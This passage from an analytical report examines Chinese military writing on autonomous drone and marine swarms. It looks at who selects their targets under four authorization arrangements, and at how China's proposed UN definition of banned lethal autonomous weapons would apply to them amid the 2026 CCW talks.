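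China was further behind. Qiu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Chinese researchers working on mixed swarms were still testing networks and simple decisions. They mention a 2018 trial, led by the Shenyang Institute of Automation, in which aircraft and boats tracked a small, fast vessel near the coast and gathered evidence about it. In a later lake trial, described in *Technological innovation and application validation of agile collaboration for heterogeneous marine unmanned clusters*, different kinds of vehicles found and followed a moving target. Their headings were off by 6.7 degrees on average. A boat with that error would be about 117 meters off course after a kilometer, which is accurate enough for watching a ship.

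Newer reviews treat communication as part of the control problem. Yan and Guan (2025) consider the two together for mixed swarms in *Development Status and Key Techniques for Cross-domain Swarm of Maritime Unmanned Systems*. Li Wenkui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for designing them together in *Heterogeneous formation control technology for unmanned marine vehicles*.

Qiu and colleagues write that marine systems still cannot carry out missions entirely on their own, so people have to command them and intervene as the mission unfolds. They expect this to remain the main way of using the systems for some time, but they recommend moving from small groups to large ones and from "fewer people" to "no people". They thus treat human intervention as a response to the present state of the technology, much as the CETC engineers who write about loitering munitions do. "No people" may refer to crews,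 so it is unclear whether anyone would still approve an attack.

In *Development Overview and Inspiration of Collaborative Application of Heterogeneous Unmanned Clusters at Sea*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) favor greater machine autonomy. They come from the Naval Research Institute, the Naval University of Engineering and a PLA unit in Qingdao. They count full autonomy among the defining features of a swarm and want the swarm to have no center, but they also want to combine observations from crewed and uncrewed vessels. *Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies* (2024) lists a conflict between autonomy and controllability among the problems of such systems.

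### Four missions and who identifies the target

The missions proposed for these vehicles require someone to recognize different things. Qiu and colleagues assign patrols, reconnaissance, mine clearance and anti-submarine work to boats, and add "time-sensitive strike" for underwater vehicles. *海上无人集群发展及技术体系研究* ("Development and technology of unmanned swarms at sea"), a 2024 paper by Yang, Zhao and colleagues at a ship design institute in Shanghai, covers attack, anti-submarine work and mine countermeasures.

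A blockade, one of the Taiwan scenarios Ditter finds in Chinese writing, requires the most knowledge about each ship. Large merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, but a crew can switch the transmitter off or send a false name. Even after identifying a ship, a navy must follow the law of naval warfare, which allows it to capture a merchant ship it reasonably believes is running a blockade, but to attack only if the ship clearly resists after a warning. Someone has to give the warning and judge the response. An interception model that treats every arrival as a target assumes that someone has already done this, or that the boats will only block the ship's way.

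Clearing mines is the easiest case for autonomy, because mistaking an old barrel for a mine usually wastes only an explosive charge. Laying mines is harder to justify, because a modern sea mine may detonate in response to a ship's noise, magnetism or pressure wave without human approval. On the Chinese scale, this puts the human outside the loop. Navies have accepted such weapons for generations, which gives underwater swarms a precedent that armed aircraft lack. The precedent is limited, however, because a swarm can search for ships instead of staying near a place an officer chose, as a mine does.

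Qiu and colleagues also discuss devices that lie hidden in sensitive waters for long periods until someone activates them remotely. They call these devices fully autonomous and describe a first set of equipment with both sensors and weapons, though the passage does not clearly separate Chinese systems from foreign ones. The activation order is a real human decision made close to the time of the attack, but the officer who gives it would be approving a particular target only if they knew which ship was overhead.

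Anti-submarine search relies mostly on acoustic evidence. A vehicle might send ten seconds of recorded noise, compressed to 80,000 bits, which takes about a minute and a half to arrive over 10 kilometers. A submarine moving at five knots travels a little over 200 meters in that time, so a vehicle that can keep following it has time to wait for an answer. A mistake would be very serious, since the contact may be a neutral submarine or one that carries nuclear weapons. This favors using the swarm to search and leaving the attack to a crewed ship or aircraft, so that the swarm does not have to choose targets autonomously.

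Harassment requires human decisions even when it involves no weapon. Yunzhou's term "invasive" is a political judgment, because whether a fishing boat is intruding depends on whose waters it is in, which a camera cannot detect. An official has to draw the boundary and decide which vessels the unmanned boats should drive away. Unmanned boats that press too closely can also sink a small vessel and drown its crew.

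### Compared with swarms in the air

Like the papers on assigning targets to aerial drones, much of the marine research starts after a person or machine has designated the target. *Research on Game Confrontation of Unmanned Surface Vehicles Swarm*, for example, trains simulated boats to surround boats it has already designated as enemies. The omission of that step is weak evidence of what a navy would permit, about as weak as in the aerial papers.

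The practical case for leaving people out is weakest for surface boats, because they can use radio and their targets are slow. Attacks by fast boats are an exception. The Defense Post describes a Chinese robot boat that exceeds 50 knots, or about 93 kilometers per hour. At that speed, it would cover the last five kilometers to a ship in a little over three minutes. An officer defending the ship could still look at several such boats in that time, but probably not at 56.

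Difficult communication is a stronger reason to let underwater vehicles attack without human approval than it is for other drones, but underwater vehicles can also wait longer for permission. An aerial drone that waits uses up its fuel or battery within an hour or so. An underwater vehicle can often rest on the seabed or drift for much longer, and Qiu and colleagues mention a glider from Tianjin University that attempted a four-month voyage in 2018. A commander could therefore order underwater vehicles to find a ship, follow it and come up to request permission before attacking. This works best against ships at anchor or on a known route. A warship passing once at 30 knots would travel almost three kilometers in the three minutes a vehicle might spend rising to request permission, and a slow vehicle would not catch it again.

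## Who chooses the target in Chinese swarm writing

Chinese writing on swarms describes four arrangements for choosing targets. Under one, for example, an underwater vehicle requests permission before attacking a ship. The arrangements differ in how much an officer knows about a target when she commits the swarm to attack it. The table shows what each would mean for a swarm sent against a missile battery that threatens a landing fleet.

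| Who chooses the targets | The officer's order | What the swarm may attack |
|---|---|---|
| People, before launch | "Destroy the four launchers at these positions" | Those four launchers |
| A person, strike by strike | "Find the launchers and report each one" | Each launcher she approves |
| The swarm, within limits and subject to a veto | "Attack launchers in this valley until noon" | Any launcher it finds there, unless she cancels |
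| The swarm, from the commander's intent | "Keep the battery from firing on the fleet" | Whatever it judges necessary, such as a launcher, a radar, a supply truck or a bridge |

The loop scale describes whether a person has to act before a strike, so it does not capture the first arrangement well. In that arrangement, an officer chooses every target before launch, and nobody has to do anything afterward. In the last arrangement, the officer may not even know what kind of object the swarm will attack.

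### Bee swarms, goose flocks and motherships

Chinese plans for "bee swarm" attacks usually belong in the first row. Enough drones arrive at once to saturate the defense, and they attack targets that planners chose beforehand. Luo, Wu and Wang of a PLA unit, who called for research on swarm tactics in 2019, trace the idea to a Soviet navy commander of the 1980s who wanted to overwhelm American carrier groups with missiles fired from several directions within a short time.

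Choosing the target in advance suits this tactic because an officer makes only one targeting decision, even if 100 drones attack the same destroyer. But a destroyer moving at 30 knots can be 28 kilometers away half an hour after a scout has spotted it, so the drones have to find it again and pick it out from the ships around it. Planners fix the target before launch whether they order an attack on one named ship or on "the carrier group", but the second order leaves the drones more choice.

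PLA writers also describe "goose flock" and "mothership" warfare. These terms refer more to how the drones travel than to who picks the targets. A goose flock flies in formation behind a leader, which could be a crewed aircraft or another drone. The formation looks the same either way, but only a crewed leader has people on board, close enough to approve strikes over a short radio link.

A 2023 PLA Daily article on crewed and uncrewed units working together describes drones that hold formation, avoid threats automatically and carry out "relatively autonomously" the tasks that crewed platforms give them. Whether the crew chooses the targets depends on how specific the task is. If the crew orders the drones to destroy a particular radar, it has chosen the target, but an order to clear a valley leaves much of the choice to the drones.

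In mothership warfare, a person is certain to have control only until the drones are released. Drones released 100 kilometers from a coast and flying at 100 kilometers per hour take an hour to arrive. A bridge will still be where the officer saw it, but a missile launcher may have driven 30 kilometers. To attack launchers, the drones therefore need either a link to someone who can approve a new target or permission to choose one themselves.

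### The article from Unit 66133

Luo and colleagues, who belong to PLA Unit 66133, describe a different kind of saturation attack, in which the swarm observes the battlefield, carries out the operational plan on its own, selects its targets and divides the attack among its drones. It also matches munitions to targets, jams the enemy and strikes from several directions. Luo and colleagues do not mention an officer who approves the targets or can cancel a strike.

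Although this sounds like the last row of the table, two phrases in the article suggest that the swarm is given less authority than that. The article describes the swarm as carrying out a plan, which somebody presumably wrote, and elsewhere as fighting autonomously "as programmed in advance". Such a program could contain a list of ships, a description of the ships to look for or a ranking of which matter most.

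A fixed list is the least likely of these, because the swarm would have little left to select. But the authors never say that the swarm works out what its commander wants. Their proposal fits best in the third row, without the veto. The swarm chooses targets within limits that people set beforehand, and nobody overrules its choices.

The authors' arguments for swarms support letting the swarm choose its target less well than they support the attack itself, because the same arguments would hold if an officer had picked the ship before launch. They estimate that a small swarm drone costs $1,000 to $10,000, so 100 would cost at most $1 million. They also argue that a swarm without a center survives the loss of individual drones, and that a ship may detect small drones too late to use its missiles.

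Their best argument is that a swarm coordinates itself by forming groups and assigning tasks during the attack. They write that few armed forces could afford a traditional saturation attack, which needs many launch platforms, a large stock of weapons and a way to coordinate them. Self-coordination is a good reason to let the drones decide which of them attacks from the north, but Luo and colleagues give no separate reason for also letting the swarm select targets.

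They expect unmanned warfare to become a relatively independent phase before the main strikes, as electronic warfare already is, and want to use it from the first battle onward. A mistake at that point could be especially serious, because an attack on a neutral ship might bring another country into the war. They conclude more cautiously that the PLA still has to find swarm tactics that fit its missions, theory and equipment before swarms can become a main weapon.

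A PLA colonel has called autonomous swarms the main mode of future warfare. That could be true under any of the four arrangements, because a swarm that flies to 50 targets picked by a headquarters also fights autonomously. In a 2024 newspaper article that Ditter summarizes, specialists from the Academy of Military Sciences were also enthusiastic but cautioned that autonomous platforms could not yet replace most soldiers. Both forecasts concern who will do the fighting, which an army could hand over to drones while its officers still choose the targets.

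### Concepts that leave the strike to people

In most Chinese academic concepts for using swarms, a person decides whether to strike, unlike in the engineering papers that begin with a finished target list and mention no operator. Many of these concepts leave the decision to a person by giving the swarm tasks other than striking. A 2022 article in the journal *Command, Control, and Simulation* listed naval missions that suit swarms, including four in which the swarm can support an attack without carrying it out: long patrols, close reconnaissance of enemy shores, jamming and guiding long-range weapons.

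Authors at the PLA Navy's Dalian academy wrote in 2023 that drones would surely become the "killer weapon" in operations against Taiwan. But none of the three missions they propose, as Ditter summarizes them, requires a drone to destroy anything. The missions are warning ships of incoming missiles, reconnaissance, and jamming radars and communications. The reconnaissance drones send the information they collect to a command ship, where officers use it to make decisions.

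In 2022, Yue Lijun, Wang Fan and Zhao Chaoxian also proposed a command ship. It would direct helicopters, ships, drones, robot boats and underwater vehicles and combine their reports into one picture. The unmanned vehicles would clear mines and carry out strikes, either alone or in swarms. The ship is the obvious place to approve those strikes because all the information comes together there. Ditter does not report whether Yue, Wang and Zhao require such approval.

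In a PLA Daily article on precision strikes (2021), people also help choose the targets. The article describes a sequence of finding, identifying, tracking and striking a target, then assessing the result, with command involved at every step. Software would search sensor data and public sources, recognize faces and predict where a target will go. The article calls for combining this analysis with human thinking and experience to identify the core of the enemy's command system.

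"Combine" doesn't specify who decides if the software and the officer disagree. The article's own example supports leaving the decision to the officer. It says the United States found Osama bin Laden in 2011 through big-data analysis. But American analysts studied his compound for months, were still unsure that he was there, and left the decision to the president. Software can find a person without deciding whether to attack him.

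A 2024 study led by Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, simulates a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed aircraft and missiles against mobile threats that are well hidden and widely dispersed. Large drones search from high altitude, and small ones fly closer to targets whose data needs confirming. The study is harder to classify because Ditter's summary does not specify whether this confirmation comes from an officer looking at a picture or a program comparing two sensors.

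The force also has a missile with a range of 1,200 kilometers that detects and destroys sources of radio signals. Officers choose the target when they fire it at a radar they have already located, but they choose only a type of target and a place when they fire it into an area to attack whatever starts transmitting. The missile can therefore belong in the first or third row, depending on how officers use it.

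### The island landing, phase by phase

The 2020 landing concept from the National University of Defense Technology shows how one operation could mix the four arrangements. It describes a contested landing as the most complex joint operation and divides it into a crossing, a landing and the fighting inland. Ditter lists ten tasks for swarms in these phases but does not say who would approve strikes, so the last column of the table shows which arrangement would suit each task.

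| Phase | Task for the swarm | Arrangement that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Watch the enemy and the sea | None needed, because the swarm attacks nothing |
| Crossing | Deliver medicine, food and equipment | None needed |
| Landing | Report small changes to the command post | None needed |
| Landing | Lure and jam radars | Fixed targets for known radars, area and type for new ones |
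| Landing | Destroy fortifications and hidden strongholds | Fixed targets for known positions, approval for hidden ones |
| Inland | Clear obstacles behind enemy lines | Approval of each obstacle |
| Inland | Watch for enemy attacks | None needed |
| Inland | Find targets for long-range weapons | Approval by the unit that fires |
| Inland | Form the front line in the most dangerous attacks | Approval, or area and type when speed matters |
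| Inland | Cover crewed aircraft | Area and type |

The swarm does not need to select any targets during the crossing, but the enemy positions it records can become the target list for the landing. An officer who uses the list has to know how old each entry is.

A person could realistically approve each strike while the landing craft approach. If the craft start ten kilometers from the beach and move at 20 kilometers per hour, they need half an hour to reach it. An officer who takes ten seconds to judge a target could check 60 suspected strongholds in ten minutes. The swarm would also supply information for these judgments, because it reports small changes to the command post to support its decisions. This reporting is the best evidence that the concept was meant to keep a headquarters involved during the landing.

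Once troops are ashore, waiting becomes more dangerous. If the officer takes ten seconds to judge whether to destroy a machine gun that fires ten rounds a second, it can fire 100 rounds in that time. She might therefore give the swarm permission in advance to attack any position that fires on the beach. But her own soldiers are shooting from the same beach, so the swarm would have to work out which side fired each shot.

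Inland, clearing obstacles is the task most likely to move toward the last row, although it sounds like engineering work. An officer would naturally state the order as a purpose, such as "open this road for the tanks". A swarm that interprets the order broadly could treat a minefield, a parked truck or a bus full of people fleeing the fighting as an obstacle. The officer could avoid this by approving each obstacle before the swarm clears it, which is practical because the tanks can wait a minute.

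The choice is harder for a swarm that leads dangerous attacks. The concept puts drones in front to spare soldiers. An army willing to lose many drones can have them hold fire while an officer looks at a doubtful target, but not if the drones have to stop an enemy who is shooting at troops behind them.

The PLA rehearsed part of such an operation in July 2021. State television reported that an amphibious brigade of the 73rd Group Army had used a swarm of small rotary-wing drones to lead an island landing for the first time. According to the broadcast, the drones first detected the enemy, and combat troops were then sent to strike. The magazine *Weapon* later reported that some of the drones scouted, some jammed, and some carried out suicide attacks.

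The two accounts differ on the drones' role in the exercise, since the drones themselves attacked only in the second. Even then, the organizers of an exercise normally decide where the targets stand, so a drone that dives on one shows that it can strike a target but not that it can choose one.

### Cities and the texts of 2026

Swarms in cities would have to choose among objects that stand much closer together. *Coupling Research on Unmanned Swarm Systems with Urban Offensive Operations* (2026), by Ma Jiaping, Xiao Shuchen and Li Zhihui of an air force university and an army university, studies how well swarms suit attacks on cities. It starts from three difficulties that make older equipment much less effective: fighting takes place on several levels at once, forces become scattered, and radio conditions are complicated.

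The same difficulties make most of the four arrangements harder to use. A fixed target list soon goes out of date when defenders move between rooms. Buildings block the signals that would carry an officer's approval or veto. Limiting a swarm to an area and a target type restricts it much less in a city than at sea, because "armed men in this block" may describe a few people among hundreds of residents. A swarm acting on the commander's intent needs no list or steady link, but it would have to tell the armed men from the residents without human help.

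Other texts from 2026 deal more with the speed and size of future forces than with authorization. In *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?* ("Many countries are acting: are unmanned forces on the rise?"), Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026) of the National Defense University expect "discovery means destruction" to become normal. The slogan could describe a fast human decision, although it seems to remove every step between finding a target and attacking it. If a drone reports a launcher, waits ten seconds for human approval and hits it a minute later, the attack nearly fits the slogan even though the drone did not choose the target.

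A PLA Daily article on "winning by quantity", published on 17 March 2026, gives people a clearer role. According to McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, the article uses Lanchester's square law to argue that large numbers of cheap drones can partly replace expensive weapons, provided that factories and supply lines keep up. Drones also don't tire or lose their nerve in a long battle. The article still describes people as critical for strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments.

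These three roles are consistent with most of the arrangements in the table. Strategic judgment may mean only deciding to fight. Planning objectives might include drawing up the target list, or only setting a goal such as "seize the port". Responding to sudden developments resembles a veto, but an officer can use it only if she hears about the development in time. The article is therefore compatible with a swarm that picks its own targets within a human plan, though it rules out a war run by machines.

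The proposal by Zhang Long and colleagues, in which software turns a commander's general intention into subtasks, comes closer to the last row. People still fix the targets if the software produces a list before launch and the commander approves it, but the software chooses them if it keeps interpreting her intention during the battle.

PLA Daily's article on Ukraine's Delta system did state a plain authorization rule, which lets units strike in their own area on authority delegated beforehand. The rule resembles the third row, but it applies to Ukrainian soldiers, who look at their targets before they fire. Like the PLA's wider debate on delegation, it does not establish what a Chinese swarm is allowed to do.

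### What the strategy textbooks leave out

The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Sciences, and the 2020 edition, from the National Defense University, do not specify who chooses a swarm's targets. Both praise unmanned war, but neither discusses the autonomy it would need.

One explanation is that the PLA had not yet decided. This is convincing for 2013, three years before CETC flew its first large swarm, but less so for 2020, when specialists at the PLA's technical university were already planning a landing with swarms.

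Another explanation is that the authors took human command for granted. In an army that answers to the Party, they may have seen no need to write that officers choose the targets. But PLA Daily has since repeated many times that people decide, which suggests that at least some readers needed to be told.

The textbook's silence could also mean that the PLA plans to let machines choose targets but doesn't want to say so in a book that foreigners study. The silence can't rule this out. However, an open journal published Luo and colleagues' description of a swarm that selects its own targets a year before the 2020 edition came out, which is some evidence that the PLA wasn't trying to hide the idea.

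These books most likely leave the question out because they are textbooks on strategy, which deal with the aims and conduct of whole wars and would not normally specify who approves a single shot. If so, the omission is poor evidence for either human or machine control. But an officer can still learn from these books that unmanned war is the future without learning which decisions she would have to keep for herself.

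### Western disagreement

Western analysts have filled this gap in opposite ways. A *Diplomat* article on PLA-linked research into urban swarms, which CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes, argues that the PLA wants to delegate battlefield decisions to AI and strike with minimal human oversight. In a 2017 Jamestown Foundation article, Kania likewise expected semi-autonomous or fully autonomous swarms, which the PLA might use to saturate the defenses of high-value targets.

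McCauley sees more hesitation about letting swarms act on their own. He finds that the article on winning by quantity, like other PLA writing on intelligentized war, insists on the importance of people, which raises questions about how much autonomy the PLA will allow. He thinks relying on human control could make autonomous systems less effective, and if he is right, PLA commanders may not let their swarms do everything they are capable of.

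Chinese texts support both readings. The article from Unit 66133 fits the first, and the command ships and most academic concepts fit the second. The readings are partly compatible because they often concern different levels of command. For example, a headquarters could choose all 50 targets for a bee swarm and then leave the drones alone until impact. There would be almost no human oversight during the attack, but the headquarters would already have made every important decision.

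Lim's account of Xi's distrust of his commanders makes this combination plausible. A leadership that doubts them could keep the target list for itself and leave the rest of the work to machines, bypassing the officers in between. This arrangement fails against targets that appear after launch. For those, the PLA would have to wait for a distant headquarters, trust a nearby officer or trust the swarm. This is where the two Western readings predict different behavior.

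An exercise in which drones found an unexpected launcher could help decide between McCauley and the *Diplomat* article. It would support McCauley if the drones waited for an officer's decision, and the article if they attacked at once under a general order. The reports on the 2021 landing exercise do not describe such a case.

For now, the PLA's choice may also depend less on what it wants than on what its equipment can do. The Government of Canada's *The People's Liberation Army and New Technologies in Urban Warfare*, a 2025 article in the *Canadian Army Journal*, finds a significant but narrowing gap between the PLA's stated intentions in battle and what it can carry out. If its software can't reliably recognize a launcher, the PLA has good reason to give a swarm a fixed list of targets, even if its theorists would prefer to let the swarm choose.

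## China's position at the United Nations and its swarm concepts

In papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), China's diplomats have been more specific than the PLA's strategy textbooks about which autonomous weapons they would ban. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a new protocol.

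On 13 April 2018 China's delegation told a CCW expert group that it wanted a protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), citing the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reports that the delegation limited the ban to use, so countries could still have developed and built such weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms, most likely the one whose rules barred human intervention between takeoff and landing. A ban limited to use would still permit such a contest, because flying a swarm on a test range is development.

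### The five traits

China listed five traits of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 position paper, and Elsa Kania quoted the list in Lawfare. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats it almost word for word. The first trait is lethality, which means the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill. The second is autonomy, defined as "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". The third is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The fourth is indiscriminate killing, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The fifth is evolution, which means the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

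The 2018 paper used these traits to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, so it hardly covered weapons that lacked them. In 2022 China used them to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a category of acceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the law of war. China wants to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones.

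It is less clear whether a weapon needs all five traits to be unacceptable. China writes that the traits of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that a weapon needs further traits, which would make the category even smaller, or that other traits could also make a weapon unacceptable, which would make it larger. The paper's next paragraph is more precise and proposes a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". China also asks states to prohibit unacceptable weapons in general, but its proposed legal ban is best read as covering only weapons with all five traits.

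That reading leaves a gap between the two categories. A weapon that nobody can stop but that attacks only tanks lacks the fourth trait, so the proposed legal ban would not cover it. It also fails the test for acceptable weapons because nobody can suspend it. But China proposes sorting autonomous weapons into two categories, which suggests that every such weapon belongs in one of them. If so, this weapon would be unacceptable even without all five traits, and China's general call for prohibition would cover it.

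### Three swarms put to the test

Suppose an officer launches 20 armed drones in one of three ways. In the first, she sends them against four radar stations she has picked, and the drones keep their radios off so the enemy can't detect them. In the second, she orders them to attack any missile launcher they find in a valley within the next hour, while she watches and can recall them. The third starts like the second, but after ten minutes a jammer cuts the link, and the drones keep choosing targets for the remaining 50 minutes.

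| Trait | Listed targets, no radio | Area search, recall works | Area search, contact lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | Yes if the task starts at launch, no if it includes picking the targets | No | No for the whole hour, yes for the last 50 minutes |
| No way to stop it | Yes | No | No at first, yes once contact is lost |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
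| Learning beyond expectation | No | No | No, unless the software keeps learning in flight |

An officer supervises the third swarm for the first ten minutes. For the next 50 minutes, the machines alone decide what to attack, and nobody can stop them. The definition requires human control to be absent during the "entire" task, so read literally, it would let a short period of supervision at the start exempt the rest of the mission from the ban.

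None of the three swarms has the fourth trait, because each has a list or description of what to attack. Even a swarm whose recognition software mistakes buses for launchers in half its attacks still selects targets by that list or description, so it does not kill "regardless of" targets. The law of war defines indiscriminate attacks more broadly, to include attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A swarm with very poor software might therefore break that law without meeting China's description.

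The fifth trait excludes most of the learned tactics in Chinese research, because engineers train the software in a simulator and can stop the learning before a flight. A swarm trained this way may still surprise its commander, even though it learns nothing during the mission. China does not specify whose expectations count, and a program's designer may expect behavior that an officer does not. In its 2022 paper, China asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

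Whether a ban would cover the swarms therefore depends heavily on how many traits a weapon must have to be banned. The table compares the cumulative reading with two stricter rules. One is a hypothetical treaty that drops the last two traits. The other treats every weapon that fails China's test for acceptable weapons as unacceptable.

| Rule | Listed targets, no radio | Area search, recall works | Area search, contact lost |
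|---|---|---|---|
| All five traits required | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| First three traits enough | Banned if the task starts at launch | Allowed | Banned if the last 50 minutes count separately |
| Everything not acceptable is banned | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

China's test for acceptable weapons is whether people can stop them, and it does not explicitly cover who selects the targets. The strictest rule therefore bans a swarm that people cannot stop, even if an officer chose every target. It allows a swarm that picks its own targets if people can stop it and it otherwise follows the law of war. The UN paper does not clearly require anyone to act before each strike, so a weapon could be acceptable under it with less human involvement than Chinese writers mean by "on the loop".

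The requirement that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" is also too strict to take literally, since no order can stop a drone in the last instant of its dive. A treaty would have to specify how late in an attack a recall must still work. It would also have to settle whether a swarm counts as one weapon or many, because a recall might reach 19 of 20 drones and leave an officer unable to stop the last one.

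Counting each drone separately causes another problem when the drones have different jobs. China writes that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concerns and gives reconnaissance drones as an example, although it also lists observation as part of that chain. If an unarmed scout recognizes a launcher and sends its position to an attack drone, the scout has chosen the attack drone's target. A regulator would have to examine both drones together to see that software selected the target. The 2022 paper does not mention swarms.

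Several Chinese swarm proposals fall between the two categories. For example, the swarm described in the Unit 66133 article selects its own targets. If no officer can cancel its attack, it has at most the first three traits, so it would be neither banned nor acceptable. CETC's goal of swarms that keep learning during operations comes close to the fifth trait. It is consistent with the UN paper only because the proposed ban applies only to weapons that also have the other four traits, or because CETC expects the learning to stay within human expectations.

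### Does the definition forbid anything?

Critics argue that China's proposed ban would forbid almost nothing. Kania wrote in Lawfare that China described autonomous weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions", and *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the 2018 definition "somewhat narrow". The ban would cover only weapons with all five traits in the definition, which is one of 32 possible combinations.

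Few armies would want a weapon that attacks regardless of its target and that its owner can't stop, because it would endanger the soldiers who launched it. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so using such a weapon would be illegal even without a new treaty. China could therefore sign a ban on such weapons and still build nearly every swarm that its military writers have proposed.

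China suggests modeling the five-trait ban on the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995. That same year, the Chinese company NORINCO was marketing a portable laser that could damage soldiers' eyes, so the protocol restricted a Chinese product. The five-trait ban, by contrast, would not require China to give up any swarm it is known to have.

China's proposal could be defended on the grounds that it combines the ban with measures to preserve human responsibility. China wants "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout the life of an acceptable weapon, and training for the people who develop and use it. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told a General Assembly committee that people "must remain the ultimate responsible actors". According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026),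 he named four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

This answers part of the criticism, because a state that followed these principles would need some human control over every swarm. But the 2022 paper lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. An army that requires an officer to approve every target and one that requires only a recall button could both claim to comply.

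Another defense of a narrow ban is that states deciding by consensus may accept a ban on the worst weapons first and argue about the others later. China explicitly leaves the definition open to further discussion. It also warns that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defense, and it wants negotiators to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. Rules based on these distinctions could allow a swarm to fight incoming drones quickly without giving it the same freedom against soldiers, but China does not propose separate rules for each category.

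The weakness of this defense is that a narrow ban is useful as a first step only if further limits follow. A state that wanted to avoid limits on its swarms could make the same proposal as a state that wanted to start small. China's wording alone can't show which it wants, so its conduct in the negotiations is better evidence.

### The expert group's text of 2026

The CCW expert group began drafting the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons in 2024 and finished in a session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, that were willing to negotiate from the text as it stood before that session. China spoke less often in the session's formal meetings than Russia, the United States and South Korea, the only delegations that had spoken ten or more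 times by the morning of the last day.

Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement on 5 September. China's state news agency Xinhua later relayed a Washington Post account of how American and Russian diplomats had weakened the text on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off. Tan (2026) writes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") that each country brought roughly ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

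The deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, asked states to consider ethics, and called for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. In its 2022 paper, China also called for reliable weapons and for users to observe ethics, so the deletions removed ideas that China had supported. The paper contains no equivalent of the requirement for human review, which would have affected swarms most. Under that requirement, the officer searching the valley would have had to look at each launcher before the drones attacked it, and having a recall button would not have been enough.

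Tan does not report whether China resisted the changes. The group decides by consensus, so China must have accepted the final text, but so must states that wanted stronger rules. China's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that it welcomed the deletions.

### Votes in New York and the conference in Geneva

The General Assembly can't make a treaty for the CCW, but its votes show how much support a treaty has. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In November 2024, 161 states voted in favor, three voted against, and 13 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. A year later, 156 voted in favor, five voted against, and eight abstained, according to the campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

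On 29 October 2026 the committee went further, voting 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China therefore did not vote against negotiations, but the list does not show whether it voted for them or abstained.

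The UN library's catalog entry for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the resolution that the full UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025, lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. It would be surprising if Russia had sponsored the resolution, since Russia opposed the 2026 resolution and led the resistance to a treaty. The entry may contain a mistake, so it is a poor basis for calling China a sponsor.

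The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group. A clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The final decision leaves open whether the result will be legally binding.

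China appears to have been among the more flexible states. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, lists it among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That phrase covers anything from campaigning for a protocol to not blocking one, but it fits China's statements since 2018. The article lists the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan among the states that preferred a nonbinding agreement.

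This record makes it less likely that China supports a treaty only to delay one. It does not show that China would accept a treaty that limits its swarms, because the talks ended before states had to agree on which weapons to ban. The conference also provides little evidence that a narrow definition makes agreement possible. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so a shorter list of banned weapons would probably not have changed its position.

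### The Trump–Xi talks

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in the same month. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said they discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to agree to a binding treaty. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control".

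China used the same words in 2022 to describe acceptable autonomous weapons. The statement after the summit was about AI in general, so the words may not have the same technical meaning there. If they do, the statement would allow a swarm that picks its own targets as long as an officer can recall it.

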